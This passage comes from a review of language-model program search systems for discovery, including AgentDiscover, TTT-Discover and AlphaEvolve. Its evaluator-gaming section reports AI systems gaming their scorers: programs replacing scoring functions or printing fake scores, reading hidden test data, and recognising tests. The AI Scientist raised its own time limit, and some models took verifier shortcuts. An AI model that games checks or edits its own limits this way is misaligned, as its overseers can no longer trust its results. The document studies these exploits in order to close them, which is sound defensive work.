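Their main task was to speed up attention, the central operation in most language models, on NVIDIA's B200 chips. In seven days, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 tried more than 500 directions and committed 40 versions. The final code was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open version. The agent had FlashAttention-4's source code among its references, so it was improving on expert work. One of its changes moved some fast storage from a part of the program that had plenty to two parts that had less, which made one kind of attention 2.1% faster.

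On three other GPU tasks, AVO's programs were about 31% faster than those from the best of three established search systems. Each system had about 11 hours per task, but their costs may have differed because an agent may use many more tokens in an hour.

AVO also has a supervisor that detects when the agent has stopped making progress and suggests new directions. Without it, the best program after 24 hours took 34.6 microseconds instead of 18.4 on one task, and 484 instead of 327 on another. Unsupervised agents would fix one compilation error only to expose the next, or alternate between fast, incorrect programs and slow, correct ones. Removing the reference manuals did much less harm.

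*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets several agents share a folder of scored attempts, notes and reusable tools. It prompts each agent to write a note after every evaluation, to summarize what the agents have learned after every ten, and to try something fundamentally different after five without improvement. With Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent matched or beat OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on all eleven mathematical and systems tasks. It typically needed 5 to 20 evaluations, against 60 to 100 for the others. These counts favor the agent because it can test programs itself before submitting them, as it did for every candidate on the circle problem.

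Qu and colleagues also used a take-home programming test from Anthropic, where the goal is to speed up a program that walks through a tree on a simulated processor. The starting program takes 147,734 processor cycles. One agent reduced this to 1,350, but only to 1,601 when it could not write notes or tools. Four agents sharing a folder reached 1,103 and did better than the best of four agents working separately, so the gain did not come only from running more agents.

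### How AgentDiscover works

Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, describe a system from October 2026 that divides the search into sessions:

1. The agent starts with an empty context and a folder that contains the current program and any tools and advice from earlier sessions. A briefing gives the task, the best score so far and a target.
2. It searches a database of every earlier candidate, with its score, its parents and the ideas behind it. The database also holds a lesson from each past session.
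3. It runs experiments and writes new tools if it needs them.
4. It names its idea and the parents of its candidate, predicts the score, and submits the program. A server scores the program outside the agent's workspace and replies with the result, the distance to the target and a reminder to change ideas if progress is levelling off.
5. It repeats these steps until it reaches a limit, judges that it is stuck, or has such a long context that a new session would cost less. It then writes a lesson for its successors.
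6. An optional *meta agent* reads the records of past sessions and writes advice on how to search. It cannot see the programs or the evaluator.

The next session begins with a fresh context but the same database and tools.

The database lets the agent apply a standard selection rule in one query, such as the MAP-Elites rule of selecting the best candidate for each idea. The agents' most common query counted how often each idea had been tried and gave its best score, which helps find both neglected and strong ideas. Other queries have no counterpart in an ordinary loop. In one run, an agent searched past lessons for algorithms that several sessions had recommended but no candidate had used.

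Fresh sessions save money because a model rereads its whole context at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, one session of 100 steps reads about 10.1 million tokens in total, while two sessions of 50 steps read about 5.1 million. The saving is smaller in practice, because providers charge less for text the model has recently read and each new session must study the history again. In eight replayed sessions, the agent spent an average of $4.10 before submitting its first candidate. When it had to read the same history from ordinary files, it made 1.4 times as many model calls before that submission.

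### Results at equal spending

Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran five systems on Anthropic's programming test, all with Claude Opus 5 and the same evaluator. The table gives the lowest number of cycles each system reached:

| System | Run 1, $25 | Run 1, $50 | Run 1, $100 | Run 2, $118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 | 1,010 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 | 1,139 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 | 1,151 |
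| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 | 1,190 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 | 1,652 |

In the first run, AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any other system did with $118 in either run. But giving an agent control is clearly not enough for a lead. CORAL also uses an agent, yet it lost in both runs to EvoX, which keeps the model inside a programmed loop. (CORAL's earlier result of 1,103 came from an older model but took 596 evaluations, with no spending limit.)

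With equal budgets of $10 to $200 per task, AgentDiscover also beat CORAL on GPU programming, biology, mathematics and programming contests. Its programs would have come first in seven past contests on AtCoder, a Japanese competition site. After the researchers corrected a faulty evaluator, it led on seven of the eleven tasks from CORAL and tied for first on the other four. That comparison limited each search to 100 candidates instead of equalizing spending.

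Every number in the main results is from a single run. The researchers repeated nine tasks two or three times, and AgentDiscover had the best average on all nine. On five of them, its worst run beat every other system's best. Three of the nine are datasets for one biology problem, however, so the results for 17 of the 24 problems still rest on one run each. Large leads like the one on Anthropic's test are probably real, but a small lead in one run, such as 618.0 against 618.4, would mean little. (In that case, three repeats gave 618.0 each time.)

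### Testing fresh contexts and outside advice

Starting a fresh session may help a stuck search as well as reduce its cost, because a model tends to continue the approach that fills its context. In AgentDiscover's runs, once a search had gone more than five candidates without improvement, starting a new session was associated with a higher chance of a new best score and a larger gain. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from ordinary runs in which agents often decided when to stop, so the stalls that ended in a reset may have differed from the others. Resetting a random half of stalled searches would test whether the new session caused the improvement.

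The test of the meta agent was better controlled. Farahbakhsh and colleagues copied each of five runs on a task about scheduling database transactions at three points. Each copy received one round of advice, while the original continued without it. The next agent beat the previous best within two candidates in 11 of 15 cases with advice and in 5 of 15 without it. After two more sessions, the advised copy was ahead in 10 cases, level in 2 and behind in 3.

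The early advantage is clear, but the final one is less so. Even if all 15 cases were independent, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Part of the benefit may also come from consulting a stronger model rather than from reviewing how the search went, because the advice came from Claude Opus 4.6 and the search agent was the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

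On the same task, four agents running at once with a shared database found good solutions sooner than one agent did, but at equal spending there was no clear difference. This is compatible with CORAL's result, since sharing can make four agents better than four separate ones without making them better than one agent that runs for longer.

### Whether it helps to state hypotheses

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), first released in August 2026, tested whether an agent searches better when it works like a scientist. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. In each round, the agent had to write down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, change the program, run it, and then explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stopped, a second agent took a fresh look at the problem, using a prompt from another field, such as how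 buildings carry weight.

The search used the model GLM-4.7 and about 230 million tokens, which cost a few hundred dollars. It produced a good program. On 132 datasets, the program had an average score of 0.842, against 0.803 for the standard tool STREME, and it ran 11 times as fast. (The score is the chance that the pattern found ranks a real binding sequence above a shuffled one.)

In a preregistered experiment, Smith then compared ten versions of the loop with sampling programs independently from the same model. Seven of the ten failed to beat independent sampling. The full method did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version had no scientific procedure and gave the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. On a separate test with real DNA as the comparison, the best program from the loops and the best from independent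 sampling differed by less than 0.002.

Smith concludes that agents like these only sample and recombine what training has already put in the weights. Smith tested one task and one model, which is too little to support such a general claim, and the winning version did use feedback from its last attempt. The work still supports a narrower, valuable finding that an agent can produce convincing hypotheses, predictions and explanations that don't improve its score. AgentDiscover also makes its agent predict each score, and no experiment has shown whether that helps.

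Detailed feedback looks more promising. Smith's first search stalled while a fault was deleting the reports on individual datasets, and it improved rapidly after Smith restored them. But Smith also replaced an artificial benchmark with real data and rewrote the prompt in the same period, so the effect of the reports alone is unknown.

### What agent control adds

Farahbakhsh and colleagues' main argument for agents is that the search improves with the model. A stronger model writes better candidates even under fixed rules, but as an agent it can also make better choices about which earlier work to read, which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea.

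Agents seem to need a capable model. On the circle problem, CORAL with one agent reached 2.6360 with Claude Opus 4.6 but averaged only 2.353 with the open model MiniMax M2.5, well below the 2.541 of a plain grid with one small circle added. Testing whether agents gain more from a better model than fixed loops do would require running both kinds of system with several models of different strengths.

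It is also hard to tell which part of an agent system produces the gain. An agent differs from OpenEvolve in choosing its own parents, but also in debugging its code, running experiments and spending longer on each candidate. A useful comparison would give two agents the same tools and budget but have a fixed rule choose the parents for one of them. Vesper already combines coding agents with a fixed island rule, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. I suspect debugging before submission accounts for much of the benefit on programming tasks, where a small error can make a good idea fail.

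These systems also do not hand over control completely. AVO has a supervisor, CORAL has scheduled prompts, and AgentDiscover has reminders and session limits. These are all human-designed rules for getting an agent away from an idea that has stopped working. In AVO, the supervisor had a larger effect than a library of expert documentation.

### Training for one excellent solution

The other approach is to update the model's weights during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward because people will use the trained model many times. Researchers searching for a record need only one excellent solution, so they can accept thousands of poor attempts and discard the model afterwards.

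TTT-Discover therefore maximises

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward of an attempt, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attempts that start from the same parent, and $\beta$ controls how much the best attempts count. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this is nearly the same as maximising the average reward. When $\beta$ is very large, almost only the highest reward matters.

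Each attempt affects the weights in proportion to

$$A = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]} - 1.$$

A positive $A$ makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative $A$ makes them less likely. Suppose three attempts have rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. Training for average reward can use each reward minus the mean, which gives −0.63, 0.27 and 0.37, so it encourages the second-best attempt nearly three-quarters as much as the best. With $\beta = 20$, the values of $A$ are −1.00, −0.64 and 1.64, so training encourages only the best attempt.

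No single $\beta$ works throughout a search. A large value makes early training unstable, while a small one has almost no effect later, when the attempts differ by tiny amounts. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts $\beta$ separately for each parent. It also penalizes moving too far from the original model.

The system chooses as parents the stored solutions $s$ with the highest values of

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

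Here $Q(s)$ is the best reward among the solution's children, or its own reward if it has none. $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, $n(s)$ counts how often the search has built on the solution or its descendants, and $T$ is the total number of expansions. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours solutions it has rarely built on. The rule uses the best child instead of the average child because, again, the aim is to find one excellent solution. Gupta and colleagues' tree searches used similar rules with frozen models and showed no clear advantage over greedy editing.

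At each step, the model writes 64 attempts from each of eight parents, and the system makes one update from all 512. Fifty steps produce 25,600 attempts. A run with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b costs about $500.

### What the training achieved

TTT-Discover set records on two of the three main mathematical problems. One was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that no difference between their members occurs too often. TTT-Discover lowered the best upper bound on the limiting constant from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. But the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model reached 0.380906, so more than a third of the improvement was possible without training or search.

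Training made much more difference on a GPU programming task called TriMul, where the best human program took 1,371 microseconds:

| Method, with 25,600 attempts each | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full TTT-Discover | 1,203 |
| Training for average reward | 1,986 |
| No training, same choice of parents | 2,061 |
| Training, but every attempt starts from scratch | 5,274 |
| Independent attempts without training | 5,352 |

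Building on earlier solutions gave the largest gain, and training barely helped without it. When the two were combined, ordinary training for average reward reduced the time by only a further 4%, whereas the new objective reduced it by 42%. These are single runs on one task, and more tuning might have helped the weaker versions, but the differences are large.

The system also wrote programs that would have won two past AtCoder contests, and it improved a method for removing noise from biological data. It did not beat the best human programs on a second GPU task, nor AlphaEvolve's bound on one autocorrelation problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they tried, which makes their successes more convincing.

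*ThetaEvolve* had already combined evolutionary search with training, using models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. It trains with GRPO, a standard method that compares attempts from the same prompt and aims to raise average reward. It gives a negative reward for repeating a stored program. On problems where all good scores are close together, it stretches the reward scale, and it can raise the result to a power so that near-record scores earn much more. This rescaling has some of the same effect as TTT-Discover's objective, but the user has to choose the scale for each problem.

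Training gave better results than the same search with frozen weights across two models, four problems and three random seeds. The 8-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result even without training, so that record is not evidence that training helps. More interestingly, trained models also made faster progress on other problems after their weights were frozen again. They had apparently learned something general about improving programs, which is not a goal of TTT-Discover.

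To compare TTT-Discover with ThetaEvolve, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover with a different 8-billion-parameter model, reportedly weaker than ThetaEvolve's, and fewer attempts (25,600 against 33,280). On the first autocorrelation problem, where lower is better, TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 and ThetaEvolve 1.50681. On the second, where higher is better, the results were almost equal, at 0.9472 and 0.9468.

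### Training or a stronger model

A researcher with $500 could train an open model or pay for a stronger one that stays frozen. On TriMul, AgentDiscover with GPT-6 Sol reached 2,080 microseconds on an A100 chip for $10, compared with 2,198 for TTT-Discover's program. AgentDiscover also improved the first autocorrelation bound from 1.50287 to 1.50274 for $100. Both comparisons somewhat favor the frozen models, which were newer. On TriMul, TTT-Discover never timed its programs on an A100 during its search. In the autocorrelation search, AgentDiscover could use the web, where TTT-Discover's record construction was already public. At these prices, a strong frozen model is still the sensible first choice unless the work has to stay on an open model.

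Three systems from October 2026 try to make learning during a search more efficient. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model to suggest changes to the parent program, and a stronger frozen model writes the new program. *HarnessTTT* (2026) combines agent control with training. It trains a model to design the search strategy and rewards that model when a frozen model following the strategy finds a better solution. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) keeps all the weights fixed and updates a written memory of scored attempts. The paper presents this as a more efficient alternative to training.

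## Finding and closing the gaps in an evaluator

All of these systems, whether their models are trained or frozen, search for programs that the evaluator scores highly, so they can find errors in the score as well as good programs. This can happen without any model intending to cheat. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used evolution, without a language model, to design a circuit that would produce a steady electrical wave. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, reports that the winning circuit was a radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It earned a near-perfect score because the evaluator sampled the output for only two milliseconds, during which the signals looked steady enough.

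### Why selection finds scoring errors

Each candidate program is another chance to trigger an error in the evaluator. If one program in 1,000 does, a search of 1,000 programs has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a search of 5,000 has a 99% chance. Selection then keeps only the errors that raise a program's score, because the search drops low-scoring programs and keeps editing high-scoring ones.

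The triggering edit can be tiny. When a language model reads a long text, it stores data about every token in a memory called the KV cache, which can take up more space than the model itself. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to look for rules that discard most of this cache with little loss of accuracy. Each candidate had to rank the tokens and return the $k$ most important ones. The first line of code below does this, and the second is what two of the searches produced:

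```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # the k highest-scoring tokens
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # every token, in a new order
```

Without the last five characters, the program discards nothing. Both programs should have discarded 88% of the cache, but the evaluator never counted the tokens, so they scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 of a full cache. With the line corrected, they scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.6 of the team's best rule. A small open model made these edits, which look like ordinary mistakes.

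An inflated score then affects the rest of the search. In a longer run, a program without this fault had reached 90.7 by step 1,073. At step 1,264, a program with the fault scored 95.6 and became the new best, and the search did not keep the earlier program.

How far the damage spreads depends on how the search chooses parents. Greedy editing would use the faulty program as its only parent. Under FunSearch's rule at a temperature of 1, a group of programs that leads another by ten points is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. *ShinkaEvolve*'s rule is much safer. Its score term can't exceed 1, so however large the error, a faulty program gets at most twice the weight of a median program with the same number of children. MAP-Elites confines the faulty program to one cell, though its descendants may enter others.

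### Checking the whole output

Poudel and colleagues repaired their evaluator by requiring exactly $k$ different positions, all within the text. The requirement is slightly looser for rules that keep whole blocks of tokens. A program that breaks the requirement counts as invalid, however accurate the model's answers are.

Oved and colleagues found a similar gap in a benchmark about scheduling database transactions. A program has to order 100 transactions in each of three workloads so that they finish quickly. If the schedule takes time $T$, the score is

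$$\frac{10^6}{1+T}.$$

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and dropped the other 99. This cut $T$ to 46 and raised the score to 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. The evaluator's check amounted to the first line here, and the second would close the gap:

```
len(set(schedule)) == len(schedule)     # no transaction appears twice
sorted(schedule) == list(range(100))    # each appears exactly once
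```

The gap that produced the conspicuous score of 21,277 also produced a believable one. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third. It scored 4,973, only 13% more than EvoX's best program, which scheduled every transaction.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the single-transaction schedule, so three runs would have had about a 15% chance of finding it. Those two runs still changed the ranking of average scores. AdaEvolve came first with 4,766, ahead of EvoX with 4,255 and OpenEvolve with 4,229. If both faulty runs scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put it last.

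Farahbakhsh and colleagues found incomplete checks in two more benchmarks. In the table-reordering task, which rewards reuse of a language model's earlier computation, the evaluator never checked that the output contained the original rows. A program that discarded the table and returned one long row many times scored 0.994, while the best valid program scored 0.737. The fix is to compare the output with the original data before computing any score.

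The other benchmark task is to write a program that removes noise from a signal. Its evaluator did not check the length of the output, and a program that returned only two samples scored 0.9259. After Farahbakhsh and colleagues added a length check, the five search systems scored between 0.7286 and 0.7948. But the exact noise-free signal scores 0.727, lower than all five, because the formula rewards smoothness and the true signal oscillates. The researchers kept the formula so that scores would stay comparable with earlier work, so AgentDiscover's lead on this task is poor evidence that it removes noise better.

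Scoring a known right answer before the search started would have exposed that problem with almost no effort. Some deliberately bad outputs are also worth scoring, such as an empty list, a single item, a constant, and an unchanged copy of the input. Together these tests would probably have caught most of the faults in this group.

### Keeping candidates away from the scorer

A complete check doesn't help if the candidate program can change it. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that programs in its searches altered their own inputs and returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

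The best-known public case is AI CUDA Engineer, a system for evolving GPU programs that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside programmers tested some of the programs and did not get these speed-ups. Sakana then acknowledged that some programs had avoided the correctness check by exploiting a memory fault in the evaluation code.

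The underlying mistake is running the candidate and the scorer in the same process. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found this mistake in several benchmarks. In the noise-removal task, one program replaced the function that measures correlation and scored 200 million. Another printed a score in the evaluator's format and stopped, and the evaluator reported it as the result. Even loading a saved result can be unsafe, because opening some file formats can run code.

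AgentDiscover separates the two in four steps:

1. The agent works in a container that holds the task's public files but not the evaluator.
2. A server copies the submitted program into a different container and runs it there, normally without network access.
3. The program passes back only its proposed solution, in the data types that the task allows.
4. A separate process, which the candidate never enters, checks the solution and computes the score.

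This arrangement removes the route each of these exploits used. It is the best defence against interference with the scorer, but it does not fix an incomplete check, so the table of identical rows would still score 0.994.

The timer that enforces a time limit should also run outside anything the model can edit. The AI Scientist, a system that designs and runs its own machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit on each run of its code. Its developers report in *AI Finds A Way* that when one experiment ran over, the system changed the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster.

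The search system also needs to enforce the markers around the editable part of a program. Poudel and colleagues assumed that OpenEvolve would protect the code outside the markers, but its default prompt didn't mention them and its editing code accepted changes anywhere. The fault at step 1,264 was in a part of the file that was supposed to stay unchanged. The system should reject any edit outside the markers, or restore the code there from a stored copy before each evaluation.

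### Withholding the test data

In the expert-placement task, the evaluator scores each placement on the next recorded period of demand, so the task is only meaningful if the program can't see that period. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had hidden the data file from the agent, but the programs it submitted could still read it. Programs that did so raised the load balance from 0.25 to 0.44. A filter for forbidden words in the code didn't stop them, because a program can assemble a file name from pieces.

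A less obvious leak came through the feedback. The agent could see whatever a candidate printed, and every evaluation used the same data in the same order. Some candidates printed the data they received, and later candidates contained ready-made answers. These answers raised the best overall score from 0.153 to 0.201. The researchers closed both leaks by giving candidates an empty folder in place of the private data and by withholding printed output and error messages from the agent.

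Withholding error messages makes legitimate programs harder to debug, and missing reports may have helped to stall Smith's search for DNA patterns. A reasonable compromise is to give full messages on public practice data and only a score on the private data.

Hidden tests can also fail if programs can recognise them. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Wilke and colleagues with self-copying programs. The researchers tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying until the test ended. Test inputs should therefore look like the inputs a program will receive in use, and the evaluator should draw new ones regularly.

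### How exploits spread

The printed demand data shows that an exploit can take several candidates to build. An archive passes on a successful exploit just as it does a good idea, and agents that share notes may spread exploits faster.

The results for Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, are weak evidence of this effect. Vesper flagged 16.6% of one model's programs as exploits when its agents could read the history of the search and 7.8% when they could not. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

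After finding an exploit, a researcher should remove the program, its descendants and any notes that describe the trick. Keeping the program in the prompt with a warning seems risky, because language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompt.

### Rounding and luck

Numerical tolerance is a deliberate gap in an evaluator, and a search will tend to use all of it, as happened with *ShinkaEvolve*'s apparent record for 26 circles. Shrinking overlapping circles before scoring them, and checking the final packing exactly, closes this gap.

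Exact re-checking is the most reliable defence where it applies, but it works better for finished objects, such as packings and matrix schemes, than for running times or simulator results. It also confirms only the conditions that someone wrote down. For example, an exact check for repeated transactions would still accept a schedule containing only one transaction.

Noise causes errors even when the evaluator has no flaws. Suppose 200 programs all have a true score of 100, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest measurement will be about 114. A new program with a true score of 110 would then fail to beat it about three times in four, and greedy editing would discard the new program and keep the worse one.

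The fix is to retest promising programs on fresh data before they become parents. Oved and colleagues did something similar at the end of their scheduling runs, because each evaluation had used a single random workload. Retesting removed programs that had scored well by luck, but not those that produced incomplete schedules, because the same faulty check passed them again.

### Looking for gaps before the run

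Some faults are visible in the evaluator's code before the search begins. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Evaluator gaming was a frequent problem. One participant found that a program had created its own type of list and redefined what its length meant.

Bäuerle and colleagues added two safeguards to the set-up stage. A short test run let users inspect scores and pictures of the results, and a critique agent compared the problem statement and evaluator with a list of known weaknesses. They say the agent was effective at finding common faults, and users found it helpful, but exploits still often appeared during searches. They did not measure how many faults the agent caught or missed, and they describe the evidence for such tools as limited.

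Participants often dealt with the remaining faults by starting a short search, looking at what it produced, and restarting with a better evaluator. This is sensible because a fault that turns up in ten minutes takes little effort to fix. But a short search will usually miss rare faults. If one program in 5,000 triggers an error, a trial of 200 programs has only a 4% chance of finding it. The participants also had no strict limit on computing, so they could restart more often than many researchers can.

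### Reviewing programs during the run

Vesper has a second agent read each program after scoring and reject any that exploit the evaluator. On the circle problem, this reviewer rejected many programs by the stronger of two models, GPT-5.2-Codex, and none by the weaker one, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Without review, the stronger model's highest scores exceeded $10^{10}$, even though the circles were supposed to fit in a unit square.

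The alternative was a simple rule. In the runs without review, the researchers ignored any score above 3 when they reported the best result:

| Model, and whether agents could read past attempts | Programs with review | Programs without | Best score with review | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, yes | 568 | 742 | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger, no | 338 | 452 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
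| Weaker, yes | 87 | 90 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| Weaker, no | 101 | 110 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The simple rule's best scores matched or beat those of review in all four settings, although the paper's text says that review improved the stronger model's results. Review also used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs on the same budget. Each figure comes from only two runs, so the experiment can't show that review is harmful either.

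The runs without review reached 2.63599 even though programs with impossible scores could still become parents, so inflated scores don't always ruin a search. Islands may have preserved some programs that didn't exploit the evaluator, or the good packings may have appeared before the exploits.

Adding a limit on plausible scores takes very little work. For this problem, Agarwal's proven bound means that any score above 2.7169 must be wrong. But a false score of 2.64 would pass and look like a new record. Review by a second agent is better suited to such cases, although this experiment did not test how well it finds them.

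*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* concludes that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. That is plausible, but tools probably matter too. When OpenEvolve used GPT-5.2-Codex without agent tools, none of the about 1,500 programs it produced per run had an impossible score. Vesper's agents, by contrast, could read and edit files in a workspace that initially contained the evaluation code. But the small model in the cache experiments found an exploit without any tools.

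A search can also exploit the mistakes of a reviewing model. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The original evaluator was a classifier that estimated how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search found prompts that led the classifier to label safe answers as unsafe, and these prompts filled the archive. Asking a judge to compare answers proved more robust than scoring each one.

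In another system, ACES, one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. These labels determined each puzzle's place in a MAP-Elites archive. The first model added comments describing simple code as requiring advanced skills, and the second copied those skills into its labels. Removing the comments made the labels depend on the code. Removing comments before a review like Vesper's would make sense too.

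Reviewing agents are most useful for finding gaps that nobody foresaw. Once an agent finds one, a few lines of ordinary code can often close it for every later candidate, with almost no extra compute.

### When the model learns from a faulty check

If the model's weights are frozen, a fault in the evaluator affects the archive and any notes, and a researcher can remove both. The model can learn to exploit the fault regularly if the evaluator is also used to train it.

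*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies how models exploit gaps in a verifier, using logic puzzles about trains. In a simple example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The model should find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". It can instead answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which labels both trains correctly but gives no general rule. A verifier that checks only the labels accepts both answers.

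The researchers built a stricter verifier that changes the names of the trains and cars before testing the answer. A rule about red cars still passes, but a list that mentions train 0 fails. They then trained two copies of the same model, one with each verifier. The copy trained with the weaker verifier increasingly gave answers that passed that verifier but failed the stricter one. For the copy trained with the stricter verifier, the gap between the two verifiers' results stayed near zero.

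Released models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 used none. This comparison is weaker evidence about training than the controlled experiment, because the models differ in many other ways. The controlled experiment, however, covers only one kind of puzzle.

Systems that train during a search face both problems, and an objective that favours the best attempts can make them worse. For example, if two valid attempts earn 0.9 and 1 and a faulty one earns 2, TTT-Discover's formula with $\beta = 20$ gives the faulty attempt a training weight of about 2 and each valid attempt about −1. Training would then discourage the best valid attempt as strongly as a worthless one. TTT-Discover adjusts $\beta$ during the search, which should soften the effect, and discards the model afterwards.

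The risk lasts longer when researchers keep the trained model. *ThetaEvolve*'s models made faster progress on new problems after training, and a learned shortcut might transfer too. Repairing the evaluator would not remove the shortcut from the weights, so the researchers would have to restore a copy of the model from before it learned the shortcut or train the shortcut out.

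## Checking that a result is correct, new and general

Closing the gaps in an evaluator makes its scores more trustworthy, but a high score still comes from one search on one set of cases. Anyone who publishes or deploys the winning program usually claims more than that, and each further claim needs its own check:

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The result is correct | Recompute it exactly, or write a proof that a computer can check |
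| It is new | Search the literature, including under other names for the same object |
| It works beyond the cases in the search | Test it on fresh cases |
| The search was worth running | Give a well-tuned conventional method the same computing time |
| The search would find it again | Repeat the whole search several times |

Few results need all five checks. A record-setting packing mainly needs the first two, because it isn't meant to apply to other cases. A scheduling rule depends on the third, because it will be used on future jobs.

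Searching the literature to check that a result is new is an easy step to skip. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, showed within days that the model had found solutions that were already published.

### AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics

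AlphaEvolve matched the best known constructions on about 75% of its first fifty-odd problems and improved on them in about 20%. The matches are weak evidence of discovery, because the model's training data may have included those constructions. The improvements are stronger evidence, but the matches are still useful as controls, since a system that often missed known records would probably miss the best solutions to open problems too.

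Georgiev and colleagues then gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems, some solved and some open, and reported every one they tried. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It also failed on some, such as the sequence of +1s and −1s, where it reached only 380 of a possible 1,160 terms. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

Later work has already beaten several AlphaEvolve records, including those for the 26 circles and the minimum overlap problem. Such records can also leave most of a problem open. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians knew that the constant in the first autocorrelation problem was between 1.28 and 1.50992. AlphaEvolve and its successors have lowered the upper bound to 1.50274, which closes about 3% of the gap. The true constant may be very close to 1.50, but searching for better functions can't show this, because that would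 require raising the lower bound with a proof that covers every possible function.

Expert advice had a large effect on the results. One problem was to find small *Nikodym sets* in a two-dimensional grid with $q$ points along each side. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of $q \log q$ points. When the researchers told it that a set leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points existed, but not how to build one, it quickly found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched the full number.

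Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach but would have taken people too long to find. They doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

### The Kakeya construction, from program to proof

One result went from an evolved program to a machine-checked proof. The problem is to find a small Kakeya set, which is a set of points containing a complete line in every direction, in a cubic grid with $p$ points along each side, where $p$ is prime. Lines that leave the grid through one face re-enter through the opposite one.

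One of AlphaEvolve's constructions applies whenever $p$ is one more than a multiple of four. Let $g = (p-1)/4$, and call a number a square if it equals some $k^2$ modulo $p$. The main part of the set contains every point $(x, y, z)$ for which

$$x^2 + y + z + g \quad\text{and}\quad x^2 + y - z + g$$

are both squares. About half of all numbers modulo $p$ are squares, so this part takes up about a quarter of the grid.

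It is easy to see why the lines fit. Along the line $y = ax + c$, $z = bx + e$, the two expressions become

$$x^2 + (a+b)x + (c + e + g) \quad\text{and}\quad x^2 + (a-b)x + (c - e + g).$$

For any $a$ and $b$, we can choose $c$ and $e$ so that the two expressions equal $\left(x + \tfrac{a+b}{2}\right)^2$ and $\left(x + \tfrac{a-b}{2}\right)^2$. Both are then squares at every point on the line, so the set contains the whole line. This covers every direction in which $x$ changes, and some extra points in the plane $x = 0$ cover the other directions.

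The program builds the set but gives no formula for its size. The researchers therefore passed their constructions to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which derived formulas and proved them. This set has

$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

points, or 53 of the 125 grid points when $p = 5$. The researchers compared such formulas with actual counts for several primes. They then used AlphaProof, another Google system, to turn one of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

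The improvement in size is small. The best earlier construction has the same $p^3$ and $p^2$ terms, followed by an unspecified term of order $p$.
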